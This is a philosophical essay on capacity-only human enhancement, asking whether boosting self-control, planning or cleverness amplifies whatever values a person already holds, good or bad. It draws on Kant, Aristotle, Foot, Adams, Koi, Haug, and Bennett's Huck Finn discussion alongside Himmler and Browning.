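# Capacity enhancement as amplification of the values an agent already holds

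## What it means to improve capacities and leave values alone

Human enhancement is the attempt to make people better at something than good health requires. Students take stimulants to study longer, and athletes take drugs to build endurance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), writers on the ethics of enhancement usually reserve the word for biomedical means such as drugs, surgery and genetic changes. But training and tools can improve many of the same abilities, and they raise the same moral question of what happens when people get better at carrying out their aims while the aims stay the same.

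A capacity is an ability, such as self-control, attention, planning, memory or reasoning, that serves many different aims. A person's values are what she ultimately cares about and what moves her, as distinct from how well she pursues it. Capacity-only enhancement improves an agent's capacities without aiming at any particular value, motive or moral conclusion.

Much of what people propose under this heading is cognitive enhancement. Bostrom and Roache (2011), in *Smart Policy*, define it as strengthening or extending the mind's core capacities, meaning the ways an organism takes in, selects, understands and retains information and uses it to guide behavior. Prince (2026), in *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, gives memory, attention and executive functions (roughly, the abilities behind planning and self-restraint) as typical targets. Healthy people already take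 methylphenidate (Ritalin) and modafinil, hoping to focus and plan better. Estimates of how many healthy people use enhancers range from 2% to 45.6% across the international samples Prince cites. Genetic enhancement of human cognition is still a prospect, and most of the encouraging results come from animals.

Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to give people better motives, judgments or conduct. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defines it by motives alone. On his account, a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to leave her with better future motives overall. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, ask instead whether the change makes her a morally better agent, and they contrast this with functional enhancement, which boosts some function so that it does more of what it normally does. A stronger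 memory is a functional enhancement, but it doesn't make anyone kinder, and it may be a misfortune for a soldier with traumatic memories of war. Moral enhancement can be direct, instilling particular beliefs or motives, or indirect, improving the processes that produce them without fixing the result. Indirect moral enhancement overlaps with capacity-only enhancement.

### Why someone might stop at capacities

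A common reason for improving people's memory and self-control but not their motives is respect for their own judgment. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* describes autonomy as a person's capacity to define her own preferences, values and ideals, which includes reflecting on her beliefs and then accepting or changing them. A drug that made her generous would do part of that work for her, which a better memory would not. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's worry is about equality. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014), a review of 85 articles, he argues that teacher and pupil are fundamentally moral equals, whereas someone who reshapes another person's motives biologically is acting on an object.

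Defenders of moral enhancement reply that parents and schools already instil values, often in children too young to weigh them. This counts against a blanket rule that nobody may influence anybody's values. It is a weaker defense of a program aimed at adults, because adults can object and the program might remove their objections by changing their values.

Disagreement about morality is another reason. John Shook, also cited in the review, imagines a brain modification after which a person believes the right act is whatever maximizes everyone's welfare. Many people who reject that theory would deny that she had improved at all, and most who accept it would soon dispute her particular judgments. What counts as an improvement also depends on the person and their role. More sympathy may improve a cold person but overwhelm a tender one, and Douglas notes that we want different motives in a judge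 than in a parent. There is less disagreement about capacities, and *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, which compares the literatures on cognitive and moral enhancement, reports more agreement on what cognitive enhancement consists of, and on what is worth enhancing, than exists for moral enhancement.

The disagreement has limits. David DeGrazia proposes sticking to improvements that people of all reasonable moral outlooks would endorse, and ending racial hatred seems to be one. Nicholas Agar, though, makes a more practical case for improving capacities. He argues that people can already see that poverty, climate change and terrorism are bad, but lack the effort and perhaps the "enhanced nonmoral powers" to do something about them.

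Prince argues that the wish for superior intelligence owes much to oppressive norms in economies that reward test scores, credentials and output. Even if that is true, a good memory is as useful to critics of such an economy as to its supporters. But her argument does suggest that the choice of which capacities to improve reflects somebody's values, and that individual consent may not be enough to make that choice free.

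### The amplification claim, weak and strong

Amplification occurs when a gain in capacity makes an agent better at achieving the aims she already holds. People who worry about it may have either of two claims in mind, one of which needs much more support than the other.

The weak form of the claim is that a gain in capacity *can* serve bad aims, and one clear case is enough to establish it. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, gives a military example. The US Air Force has approved modafinil to help pilots fight when short of sleep, and since combat typically aims to harm the other side, a drug that makes pilots more effective will tend to increase the harm they inflict. Whether that harm is justified depends on the war. Douglas also describes a ruthless businessman who takes drugs to suppress his feelings of altruism so that he can be more efficient.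 This case is different because the businessman becomes more dangerous by removing a motive, and Douglas rightly classes it as a loss of aversion to harm.

The strong form is that a gain in capacity *reliably* makes agents better at whatever they already aim at. Let v be the good that a person's plan would do to others if it succeeded (negative if the plan is harmful), and let p(c) be her chance of success at capacity level c. The expected effect on others is then p(c) × v. On the strong form, p(c) rises with c whether v is positive or negative, so more capacity makes a good expected effect better and a harmful one worse. The weak form requires only one case in which v is negative and p(c) rises.

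A good general reason to take the strong form seriously is that plans require capacities, as the philosopher Niklas Juth observes. *Converging Cognitive Enhancements* similarly argues that money, time and contacts are useful for personal goals largely because cognition allows people to use them. Juth recommends enhancement because it would help people live by their own plans, but it would also help swindlers carry out theirs.

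Still, "reliably" does not mean "always", because more of a capacity can get in the way. The *Human Enhancement* entry gives the example of faster reflexes, which might help a combat pilot but significantly raise an airline pilot's risk of error. The strong form of the claim is most plausible for capacities that nearly every long project uses, with self-control and planning the obvious candidates.

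Neither form settles whether capacity-only enhancement would be good on balance. If most people's aims are decent, a treatment that amplified everybody's aims might do far more good than harm. Douglas also points to possible gains for people who never enhance themselves, including lower prices, faster science and help against pandemics. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, think the balance is much less favorable because it is easier to harm than to benefit, but that is a further claim that needs its own defense.

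### Override and revision

Besides amplifying an agent's values, a gain in capacity can let the agent override a first inclination. Douglas discusses the impulse to violent aggression in someone who has just been mildly provoked. A person with more self-control may feel the same impulse and not act on it. People can also override good inclinations. A debt collector who feels pity at the door may need self-control to go through with the eviction.

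A gain in capacity can also lead an agent to revise the aims themselves. Someone who reasons better may notice that two of her convictions conflict and give one of them up. Philosophers disagree about how far such revision is part of self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a family of theories on which a self-governing agent must be able to assess her motives by her own reasoning and adjust them. These theories often imply that she must be capable of changing herself. Strict "coherentists" require only that her motives be in harmony with her own point of view, whatever its origin or content, so a contented villain could easily pass their test. The entry also notes that a person can govern herself without appreciating the difference between right and wrong.

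The worry about capacity-only enhancement is strongest where amplification occurs alone. In the notation above, v then stays fixed while p(c) goes up, so anyone with a harmful plan does more harm unless something outside the agent intervenes. More capacity could reduce harm through override, when a person's judgment is better than her impulses, or through revision, which might change v itself. Neither is sure to help, since a person can also override her pity or reason her way into a worse creed.

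### Three people and one treatment

Suppose a treatment makes people follow through on their plans and has no other effect. Three people take it. One is planning a charity to pay for eye operations. Another is planning an investment fraud aimed at pensioners. The third has violent impulses that he deplores, and he has decided to walk away whenever someone provokes him.

A modest improvement at each step of a long plan can greatly raise the chance of completing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the charity and the fraud each take ten steps, that missing any one of them ruins the plan, and that before treatment each planner has a 0.8 probability of completing any given step, independently of the rest. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If treatment raises the probability for each step to 0.95, the chance of completing the plan rises to about 60%. If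 the violent man is provoked ten times in a year and walks away from each provocation with the same probabilities, his chance of getting through the year without hitting anyone also rises from about 11% to about 60%.

The charity organizer and the fraudster are both cases of pure amplification. More of the organizer's patients now get their operations, but she is no more generous than she was. The fraudster is no greedier either, but he now applies himself, so the pensioners have lost the protection that his lack of effort gave them.

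The violent man's conduct, by contrast, improves because he can override his impulses, not because he gains a new value from outside. He resembles the unwilling addict in Harry Frankfurt's 1971 discussion of free will. According to a summary in Pomona College course material, the addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have. Treatment brings the violent man's will closer to the one he wants. Whether this is a moral enhancement depends on the definition. On Douglas's account it is doubtful, since the impulse is as strong as ever and only its effect on his behavior has weakened. Earp and colleagues, who ask about the agent as a whole, could more easily count it as one. The improvement depends on his deploring the impulses, since the same treatment would have helped him take revenge if he had been proud of his temper and planning it.

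One could still describe him as a case of amplification if his real aims are the ones he endorses. That depends on what makes an aim the agent's own, and the *Personal Autonomy* entry lists several answers: her highest-order desires, her judgments about what is worth doing, her long-term plans, or what she stably cares about. These probably agree for the man who deplores his temper, but they may not for a fraudster who has a detailed plan and judges, on bad nights, that he should drop it. A real drug for following through might strengthen either the plan or the judgment, and the example is not detailed enough to settle which.

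It also leaves out how many people of each kind there are and how much good or harm each would do. And it assumes that the treatment has no other effect, which rules out any revision of values. A real gain in planning might lead the fraudster to think harder about the life he is planning, and perhaps to revise his values.

### Where the line blurs: empathy and patience

The distinction between capacities and values is clear enough for memory but much less clear for empathy, which is part ability and part motive. *Is empathy one of the Big Three?*, a study of empathy and prejudice, lists three components on which researchers have reached some agreement: perspective taking, or imagining what another person thinks and feels; affective sharing, the ability to respond to others' emotions; and empathic concern, the desire to care for them. Perspective taking looks like a capacity, and con artists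 need a lot of it to deceive people, while empathic concern is a value or very close to one.

A program that trained perspective taking and tried to leave concern alone might change concern anyway, by an amount that varies from person to person. According to *Empathy is not so perfect!*, perspective taking often leads people to share the other person's feelings and can increase their concern. It can also cause distress, particularly when people imagine themselves in the other's place, though those who can regulate their emotions are less likely to become distressed. Earp and colleagues would rather improve a higher-order control over empathy, which includes knowing when it is morally desirable to feel it. That may well be a better target, but it is no longer neutral, because judging whether someone has acquired this control means taking a view about what morality requires.

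Patience about the distant future is also hard because two different traits can look the same from outside. Economists call the tendency to give later benefits less weight "delay discounting". If a person discounts at a constant rate, which is called exponential discounting, the passage of time alone never changes how she ranks two future payments, but under hyperbolic discounting it can. A standard hyperbolic formula makes the present value of an amount A after a delay D equal to A / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.1 per day and she can have either $50 in thirty days or $100 in fifty. The $50 is worth $12.50 to her now and the $100 about $16.70, so she plans to wait for the $100. Thirty days later, she can have the $50 immediately, while the $100 is still twenty days away and worth only about $33, so she takes the $50.

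That reversal is a failure of self-control, and a treatment that prevented it would improve a capacity. By contrast, *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other* explains that economists generally treat constant discounting as a feature of rational choice, however little weight it leaves for the future. A person who steadily cares little about the next century is not failing to carry out her intentions, because she has none that concern it. Some evidence suggests that self-control and time preference are distinct in practice. Earlier work had tied measures of time preference to outcomes such as body mass index, but *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* reports a negative finding. This would be expected if the tests measure something other than self-control, although poor tests could produce the same result.

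Some philosophers hold that reason requires equal concern for all times. They could count even steady impatience as a defect of reasoning, which would put patience back among the capacities. Anyone who rejects that view has to treat the two kinds of patience separately. Helping people keep to their savings plans is capacity-only enhancement. Making them care more about people who will be alive in 2200 changes their values, even if the program is called self-control training.

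## Whether self-control and cleverness are good in a bad person

People who worry about capacity-only enhancement assume that abilities such as self-control and planning can serve bad ends as readily as good ones. Several of the best-known writers on virtue accept something close to this. They disagree about what to call such a trait in a bad person, and about whether it reflects well on him at all.

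### Kant on the cool villain

Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually known in English as the *Groundwork*, begins with the claim that only a good will is good without qualification. By a good will he means, roughly, one that does its duty because it is a duty. Intelligence, courage and perseverance are desirable in many ways, but they can do great harm when the will that uses them is bad.

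Kant says that moderation, self-control and calm deliberation help a good will to act, and he concedes that they "seem to constitute part of the intrinsic worth of the person". The ancients praised these qualities without reservation, but Kant refuses to, because without good principles they "may become extremely bad". He writes that coolness makes a villain far more dangerous and also "directly makes him more abominable in our eyes".

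The claim about danger concerns effects. Coolness raises p(c), the villain's chance of success, so other people can expect more harm from him. The claim that he is more abominable concerns the man himself, and it could be true even if he never succeeded. A poisoner who plans calmly for a month and then buys a harmless powder by mistake has harmed nobody, yet many people would think him worse than a man who loses his temper in a bar, swings a bottle and kills someone.

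Kant doesn't explain here why calm should make a villain worse, and the claim is puzzling given his own view of the good will. He says a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing, and that its usefulness adds nothing to its value. By the same reasoning, efficiency shouldn't make a bad will worse. The most likely explanation is that calm is a sign of how firmly the villain has chosen. The poisoner carried on despite having a month to think, while the man in the bar might have stopped if he had taken a minute to think.

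If that is right, a pill could make someone more dangerous without making him more wicked. Suppose the pension fraudster gets his coolness from a drug. He is a greater threat to the pensioners as soon as it takes effect. But his calm doesn't show that he has chosen firmly, since the drug would have calmed him whatever he wanted. He becomes a worse man only if he reconsiders the fraud with a clear head and still goes through with it. People who reject Kant's verdict on the villain's character can still share the worry about enhancement, because it depends only on his claim about danger.

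### Cleverness without wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to find and do whatever achieves the goal we have set ourselves. He says we praise it when the goal is noble, but it is "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a true grasp of which goals are worth pursuing.

Aristotle argues that a bad person can't have practical wisdom because reasoning about action begins from a premise about the end, of the form "what is best is such and such". On his view, only a good person sees what is really best, because wickedness makes people mistaken about it. A bad person may reason faultlessly, but from a false premise. The fraudster who thinks wealth is the best thing in life could plan as skillfully as the charity organizer and still lack wisdom.

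Aristotle allows that a clever bad man deliberates correctly in one sense, because he will reach by calculation what he set out to get, though "he will have got for himself a great evil". Aristotle therefore separates deliberating well toward a particular end from deliberating well without qualification. The evil Aristotle means here falls on the schemer. People who worry about enhancement are thinking mainly of the schemer's victims, and deliberating well toward his particular end is enough for him to harm them.

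Good dispositions aren't safe by themselves either. Aristotle thinks that people can be brave or just from birth, but that without reason these qualities do harm, much as a strong body moving without sight may stumble badly. So there is reason to worry about improving motives without improving capacities, as well as the reverse. A treatment that made people more generous but no more sensible might lead them to cause many disasters while meaning well.

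Of the two parts of practical wisdom, a drug or a training course could plausibly increase only cleverness. The other part, the grasp of ends, comes from good character. Aristotle adds that experience gives people an eye for particular situations, which is why he advises listening to older people's opinions even when they can't prove them. A sharper mind would give the fraudster better ways to get rich. It might also lead him to question whether wealth is worth so much, but Aristotle's definition of cleverness doesn't imply that it would.

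### The murderer's courage

The same problem is more awkward with courage, because people ordinarily count courage as a virtue. The British philosopher Philippa Foot, who helped revive Aristotelian ethics in the twentieth century, discusses it in her essay "Virtues and Vices". Her main example, quoted in *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, is a sordid murder that someone commits for gain or to be rid of an inconvenient person, and that he must face real danger to carry out. She asks whether we should be happy to call it an act of courage.

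Foot thinks it is at least clear that the murderer was not a coward. Another villain might also have been a coward, and one defect can neutralize another. She cites Aquinas's remark that "it is better for a blind horse if it is slow". The remark also describes what people fear from capacity-only enhancement, which would make agents more capable whether their values are good or bad.

One could say that the murderer has courage but that in him it isn't a virtue. Foot resists drawing this conclusion from a single bad act, because the man's courage will often result in good and may help him do innocent or even admirable things for his family and friends. Her reasoning is less persuasive for someone who spends most of his life on bad projects, since his courage would have few chances to do anybody good.

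Foot's own solution, which *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) reproduces, is to compare "courage" with words such as "poison" and "solvent", which name things by a characteristic power. Arsenic is a poison even when it doesn't act as one. Likewise, courage has the characteristic power of producing good action and good desires, but it isn't operating as a virtue when a murderer turns it to bad ends. We can then say that the murder "took courage" and still find it strange to call it a courageous act.

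Foot's comparison of courage to arsenic is more useful for deciding whether to call a bad person's courage a virtue than for judging how dangerous it is. Arsenic that fails to poison anyone is usually harmless on that occasion, whereas courage that fails to operate as a virtue may get somebody killed. If courage usually leads to good, as Foot's claim about its characteristic power suggests, then more of it across a whole population might do more good than harm. But that depends on what people do with their courage, and we can't learn that from an analogy.

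A reader of the 2009 post replied that courage still operates as a virtue in a Nazi who sacrifices himself for his cause, and that there is something to admire in his self-discipline. The reader granted that most of us would rather such men were weak and spineless. Kant, by contrast, thought that coolness made a villain more abominable, though he and the reader agree that such qualities make a bad person more dangerous.

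Foot had earlier treated virtues as things that everyone needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she argued in the 1950s that they are as essential to fulfilling our desires as our limbs are to carrying out our purposes. The comparison suits courage well, since courage, like our limbs, can serve bad purposes as well as good ones. It suits justice less well, because justice limits what a person may do to get what he wants.

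Robert Adams, an American philosopher, explains this difference by asking whether a virtue contains a motive. In *A theory of virtue*, a summary of his 2006 book, Adams (2010) defines virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good". Some virtues, which he calls motivational, consist partly in caring about a particular good, as a generous person cares about the well-being of others. He calls courage, self-control, patience and perseverance structural virtues, which his 2006 book describes as "structural features of the way one organizes and manages whatever motives one has" (quoted in West, 2016, *Willpower and the Cultivation of Virtue*). A firefighter and an arsonist may have to master the same fear of the same building, and the firefighter's good motive comes from something other than her courage.

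Adams thinks the structural virtues are excellences that can form part of a good character, not merely useful tools. But in *A theory of virtue: response to critics* (2010), he denies that physical strength and memory are virtues, although he counts them as personal excellences. So a treatment that improved self-control would improve a person's character in a way that a memory drug would not. That might be a reason to value it more, but it would not help the pensioners, because neither treatment gives the fraudster any concern for them.

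### Self-control for any intention

Whether a person can use self-control to do what he himself thinks wrong depends on how we define self-control. On the standard conception, as Koi (2026) calls it in *Value-deflationist self-control*, he can't, because self-control means acting on the more valuable motive when a less valuable one competes with it. Some philosophers measure that value by morality and others by the agent's own judgment. Koi, building on work by Richard Holton, instead defines self-control without reference to value, as whatever we do to keep our behavior in line with an intention when we have a motive to do something else. An intention here is a practical commitment to a plan, and the plan may be good, bad or trivial.

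If the agent's own ranking is what counts, a ruthless dictator is no problem for the standard conception, because he may sincerely rank conquest above everything else and resist whatever distracts him from it. A better test is Alfred Mele's example of Bruce, which Koi borrows. Bruce is a young man whose friends press him to join a burglary. He judges that he shouldn't, joins them anyway, and then has to control his fear to keep from running away. He seems to be using self-control against his own better judgment.

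Mele answers by redescribing Bruce's conduct. Perhaps Bruce values fortitude and finishing what he has started, and so acts on his own ranking by staying. Koi replies that, with enough imagination, we can also redescribe the dieter who refuses a slice of cake. Perhaps she really values the cake more and has merely absorbed an oppressive ideal of beauty. If any case can be redescribed like this, we would have to settle what a person most deeply values before we could say whether she had controlled herself. Koi's definition avoids this because it depends only on what she intended and which motivations opposed it.

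Koi also considers the suggestion that every choice reveals what the agent prefers, and that Bruce must therefore have preferred the burglary. Koi replies that if this were true of all behavior, ranking would be a general feature of action and would not belong in a definition of self-control. If it were true only of self-controlled behavior, choices would reveal preferences when motives conflict but not when a person acts wholeheartedly, which would be surprising.

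On Koi's account, the fraudster who judges, on bad nights, that he should drop his plan could use self-control to silence his doubts and carry on, as long as he still intends the fraud. Amplification may therefore extend beyond what people care about most to plans they themselves condemn. Self-control can also suppress decent impulses. In another of Koi's examples, a professional named Johnny despises his boss for taking his bad moods out on female employees. Johnny wants to speak up for them, but he makes an effort to hold himself back and is disgusted with himself for doing so.

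Self-control tends to work better for intentions the agent judges best, whether or not he is right. Koi points out that judging an option better gives us some extra motivation to choose it, and that we can rehearse our reasons when we waver. Bruce has neither advantage, so his self-control is more likely to fail, which is good for the householder. A convinced villain has both, because he thinks his plan is best.

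Koi argues that self-control so defined is still worth having, because we can value an instrument for its good uses even though it has bad ones. People use reason both to resolve international crises and to create them, and we don't conclude that reason is worthless or that only the peacemakers are using it. This is a strong argument that the concept of self-control is neutral, but it can't establish how much self-control wrongdoers have or how often more of it would lead them to do more harm.

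### If the virtues come together

Aristotle would resist calling a villain courageous or temperate. In the last chapter of Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that nobody can be good in the strict sense without practical wisdom, or practically wise without moral virtue. Anyone with practical wisdom will therefore have all the virtues. People who say that someone can have one virtue and lack another are, he thinks, right only about natural virtues. On this view, known as the unity of the virtues, real self-command requires good ends, and the cool villain has only an imitation of it.

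Kant's admirers can say something similar. Vujošević (2024), in *Kant on self-control*, argues that readers have relied too heavily on the *Groundwork* passage and so have seen Kantian self-control as a mere tool for carrying out decisions. She thinks it can also be used to resist the temptation to lower one's moral standards when choosing ends. Both uses involve turning attention away from feelings and impressions that would otherwise sway the mind. Kant's example of a wicked person who kept firmly to his principles is the Roman dictator Sulla. Vujošević's account implies that such a ruler has plenty of self-control in pursuing his goals but too little in choosing them.

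If either view is correct, "self-control" in the full sense is a misleading name for what a drug might provide. A program that promised to build real self-command would have to address people's ends, and so would no longer be capacity-only enhancement. Vujošević's account also allows a more hopeful outcome. If the same control of attention helps people both keep their plans and choose decent ones, strengthening it might lead some of them to revise their aims. But this requires someone who recognizes a moral standard and is tempted away from it. Kant thinks ordinary human reason always has that standard in view, and anyone who doubts this will expect less from the treatment.

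Cleverness is still dangerous in a bad person even if the virtues are unified, so that no one can have one without having them all. Aristotle himself holds that clever people can achieve bad aims. The victims of a successful fraud lose their savings whether the fraudster had real perseverance or an imitation of it, and renaming the trait doesn't change p(c).

Readers of Aristotle also disagree about how much wisdom requires. On a strict reading, no one with unruly desires can be wise, and that excludes the violent man who walks away from provocations. On a more generous reading, strong-willed people who resist their bad desires can be wise. On either reading, the man's self-control makes his neighbors safer.

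Bradley's *A Theory of Virtue*, a review of Adams's 2006 book, reports that Adams rejects the unity of the virtues and thinks a person can have some virtues without having them all. Adams also thinks virtues divide into smaller modules for different kinds of situation, such as physical and moral courage. On this view, someone could become more persevering without becoming kinder. Modularity also counts slightly against the strong form of the amplification claim. If perseverance is modular too, a student who learned to persist at her essays might be no more persistent in committing a fraud or running a charity.

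### If self-controlled people rarely struggle

Kant's villain and Mele's burglar both suggest a person who masters feelings that would otherwise stop him. Haug (2021), in *Trait Self-Control, Inhibition, and Executive Functions*, doubts that highly self-controlled people are much like this. The traditional model of self-control is what Aristotle called continence, in which a person overcomes desires that conflict with her judgment. Aristotle contrasted it with temperance, in which such desires seldom arise. Haug argues that people who score high on measures of self-control are like the temperate in having few conflicting desires, but that they achieve this by managing their situations and attention. He calls this the indirect harmony hypothesis.

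Self-controlled people might study in the library, where there is less to distract them, or look away from chocolate. They might also buy the smaller tub of ice cream out of habit, without noticing any temptation. In several studies that Haug cites, self-controlled people reported having fewer conflicting desires than average and putting less effort into resisting them.

Laboratory tests also count against the picture of self-control as an iron will. In a Stroop test, people see the name of one color printed in another and must name the ink color, resisting the urge to read the word. Saunders and colleagues compared performance on this and a similar test with people's own ratings of their self-control, and found "little-to-no relationship" across five studies. Haug finds a slightly stronger link with the ability to switch between tasks. Pfeffer and Strobach found a correlation of 0.19 in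 size between that ability and self-control, and Fleming, Heintzelman and Bartholow found one of 0.18 for the related trait of conscientiousness. Correlations this small account for less than 4% of the variation between people.

Haug claims only that the hypothesis is plausible. Many of the measures are questionnaires, and people may not know how they manage to resist temptation. Weak correlations with laboratory tests could also mean that the tests are poor guides to daily life. The studies compare people who already differ, so they don't show what would happen to a particular person whose power to suppress impulses suddenly improved.

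If Haug is right, a drug that only strengthened impulse suppression might amplify people's aims less than its supporters hope and its critics fear. Teaching people to arrange their surroundings might do more. In the earlier example, better restraint raised the violent man's chance of a year without hitting anyone to about 60%. Suppose he instead goes untreated but stops visiting the bar where eight of his ten provocations took place. He still has a 0.8 chance of walking away from each of the other two, so his chance for the year is 0.8 squared, or 64%.

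Indirect methods are just as useful to the fraudster. If he could automate eight of his ten steps so that they never failed, his chance of completing the fraud would also be 64%. The harmony Haug describes is between a person's desires and his own judgments, and those judgments may be terrible. Koi's definition also allows this, since it leaves open how people keep to their intentions. Avoiding inner conflict could even make a wrongdoer more dangerous than suppressing it would. A debt collector who has to suppress his pity at every door may one day fail, but one who sends all his demands by letter may never feel any pity.

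## When weakness of will prevents a wrong

A debt collector who pities the families he evicts may sincerely believe that he ought to evict them. If pity stops him from evicting one family, he will think he has failed in his duty, but the family will keep its home. Unlike the fraudster, he wants to do right but is mistaken about what that is, so more willpower would make him follow a bad morality more consistently.

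Philosophers call acting against one's own considered judgment akrasia, or weakness of will. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* suggests that people behave badly either because they are mistaken about what they ought to do or because they know what is right and fail to do it. A stronger will helps people who know what is right. But someone can be both mistaken and weak-willed, and then his weakness, which usually looks like a defect, may protect other people from his mistake.

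### Huck Finn and the slave hunters

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) is the best-known discussion of such a person, and it looks at what happens when sympathy conflicts with a bad morality. Bennett calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he admits that he can't prove his own are better. He uses "sympathy" for any kind of fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness or reluctance to bring misfortune on them. Sympathy is a feeling and not a judgment about what one ought to do, and it can mislead people with good principles too. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may want to hold the child close and keep the doctor away, and she might be wrong to do it.

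In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy of thirteen or fourteen who is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a runaway slave owned by Miss Watson. In chapter 16 they believe they are close to free territory, and Jim talks excitedly about his plans. He will save money to buy his wife out of slavery, and then their two children. If the children's owner won't sell, he will have someone steal them. Huck is horrified. He grew up in Missouri, where people treat slaves as property like any other, and he thinks he is helping to rob Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once he feels "light as a feather".

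As Huck sets off, Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim ever had and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick, but he keeps paddling because he thinks he has to. Then two armed men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out, so he says the man is white. Huck concludes from this that he "warn't man enough" to do right, not that slavery is wrong. Since he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest.

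Bennett points out that all the reasons Huck considers are reasons to give Jim up. Huck knew that Jim was running away and could have told somebody. Miss Watson had done nothing to deserve such treatment, and Jim's children belong to a man Huck has never met. Against these reasons he has only his feelings. Jim's remark about promises weakens Huck's resolve without giving him a new argument, since promises to slaves probably don't count in his morality. With a little more self-control, Huck would have told the men the truth, and they would have seized Jim.

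### Himmler on staying hard

Heinrich Himmler led the SS, ran the Nazi concentration camps and organized the murder of millions of Jews. On October 4, 1943, he addressed senior SS officers in Poznań, in occupied Poland. In the translation in Yad Vashem's *From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan*, he says most of them know what it is like to see a hundred corpses side by side, or a thousand. He says they have stood fast and "stayed decent", and that this has made them hard. He claims a moral right to kill the Jews and a duty to the German people to do it. He promises death to any SS man who has stolen even one mark from the victims.

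Bennett takes this to be the language of a real, though wicked, morality, and he thinks Himmler felt sympathy pulling against it. Himmler later boasted that his men had kept to a narrow path between becoming "heartless ruffians" and becoming soft and having nervous breakdowns. He wanted them to keep their human feelings and kill anyway. Himmler himself suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician thought expressed a division in his mind, and Bennett agrees.

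Himmler's account should be treated with caution, because he was speaking to men whose loyalty he needed and had a motive to describe mass murder as a noble sacrifice. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, made a similar claim about himself after the war. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* quotes him as saying that he was at heart "a very sensitive man". The philosopher Hannah Arendt believed that Himmler did feel what she called "animal pity". But in a passage reproduced on the quotation site WIST, she says he taught the killers to pity themselves for the horrible things they had to watch as part of their duty. If she is right, a killer can sometimes redirect his sympathy instead of overpowering it.

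The danger of a stronger will doesn't depend on what Himmler felt, because he worried about his men's feelings. A treatment that strengthened their self-control without changing their emotions would have come close to what he wanted for them.

Bennett also discusses Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who seems to have felt no such conflict. Edwards taught that God justly condemns sinners to eternal torment, and that the saints in heaven will watch them suffer without pity. Bennett calls this morality worse than Himmler's, although Edwards tortured nobody. More self-control would make the most difference to persecutors who still feel pity, and little difference to one with Edwards's outlook, who would have no pity to overcome.

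### Taking away a brake

Suppose a man judges, after some thought, that he ought to do something that is in fact seriously wrong, but an inclination against doing it sometimes stops him. If his self-control improves and nothing else changes, he will act on his judgment more often and so do the wrongful thing more often.

The treatment amplifies the values he already holds by letting him override his decent inclination. The argument assumes that the treatment doesn't also lead him to revise his judgment.

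Bennett doesn't recommend weak wills, because he thinks good principles help people behave decently when they are angry, depressed or selfish and their sympathies have faded. He wants people to test their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when his experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. But Bennett won't give his sympathies "a blank cheque". He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that the ghastly things people saw there shouldn't have changed their minds. If Huck had come to reject slavery on principle, willpower would have helped Jim. But Huck doesn't reject it, and until somebody like him does, weakness of will may be all that restrains him.

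Real people like Huck are hard to identify. *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024), an excerpt from a history of a German police battalion, describes middle-aged reservists who were ordered in 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Their commander offered to excuse anyone who was not up to it. Perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. Most of those who refused said they were "too weak" to kill, not "too good", which sounds very like Huck. But Browning thinks they said this to avoid reproaching their comrades, so some of them may have judged the killing wrong without saying so.

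One of the battalion's officers, Captain Hoffmann, had severe stomach cramps, which Browning attributes at least partly to the killings. Hoffmann hid his illness for as long as he could to keep his command. Browning describes him as a man "whose body rebelled against the terrible deeds his mind willed". Hoffmann eventually lost his post because of the cramps, but the battalion went on killing.

Some of the men who did shoot may also have been weak-willed. Almost all the shooters were horrified at first, and they were old enough to know the moral standards of Germany before the Nazis. Browning thinks that many killed because they couldn't bring themselves to break ranks. Werner Schwenker, a detective who took part in shootings elsewhere in Poland, testified that he had feared being thought a coward (70 Voices, *My Chances of Promotion Would Be Spoilt*). If some of these men believed that the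 killing was wrong but lacked the nerve to refuse, they were weak-willed in the ordinary way, and more self-control might have saved lives. Nobody knows how many such men there were, or how many others refused out of a weakness like Huck's.

### Schaefer's case for stronger wills

Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, thinks that weakness of will does far more harm than good. He opposes large programs that would instil particular moral views, because whoever runs them may be wrong and because they would suppress disagreement. He proposes improving people's reasoning and reducing their weakness of will (akrasia) instead. His main example is a person who recognizes that she ought to give a lot of money to charity, because it would save lives, but remains tight-fisted. Helping her do what she already thinks right would give her more control over her own life without anyone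 telling her what to value. Schaefer mentions treatment for addiction and poor impulse control as existing ways to reduce akrasia.

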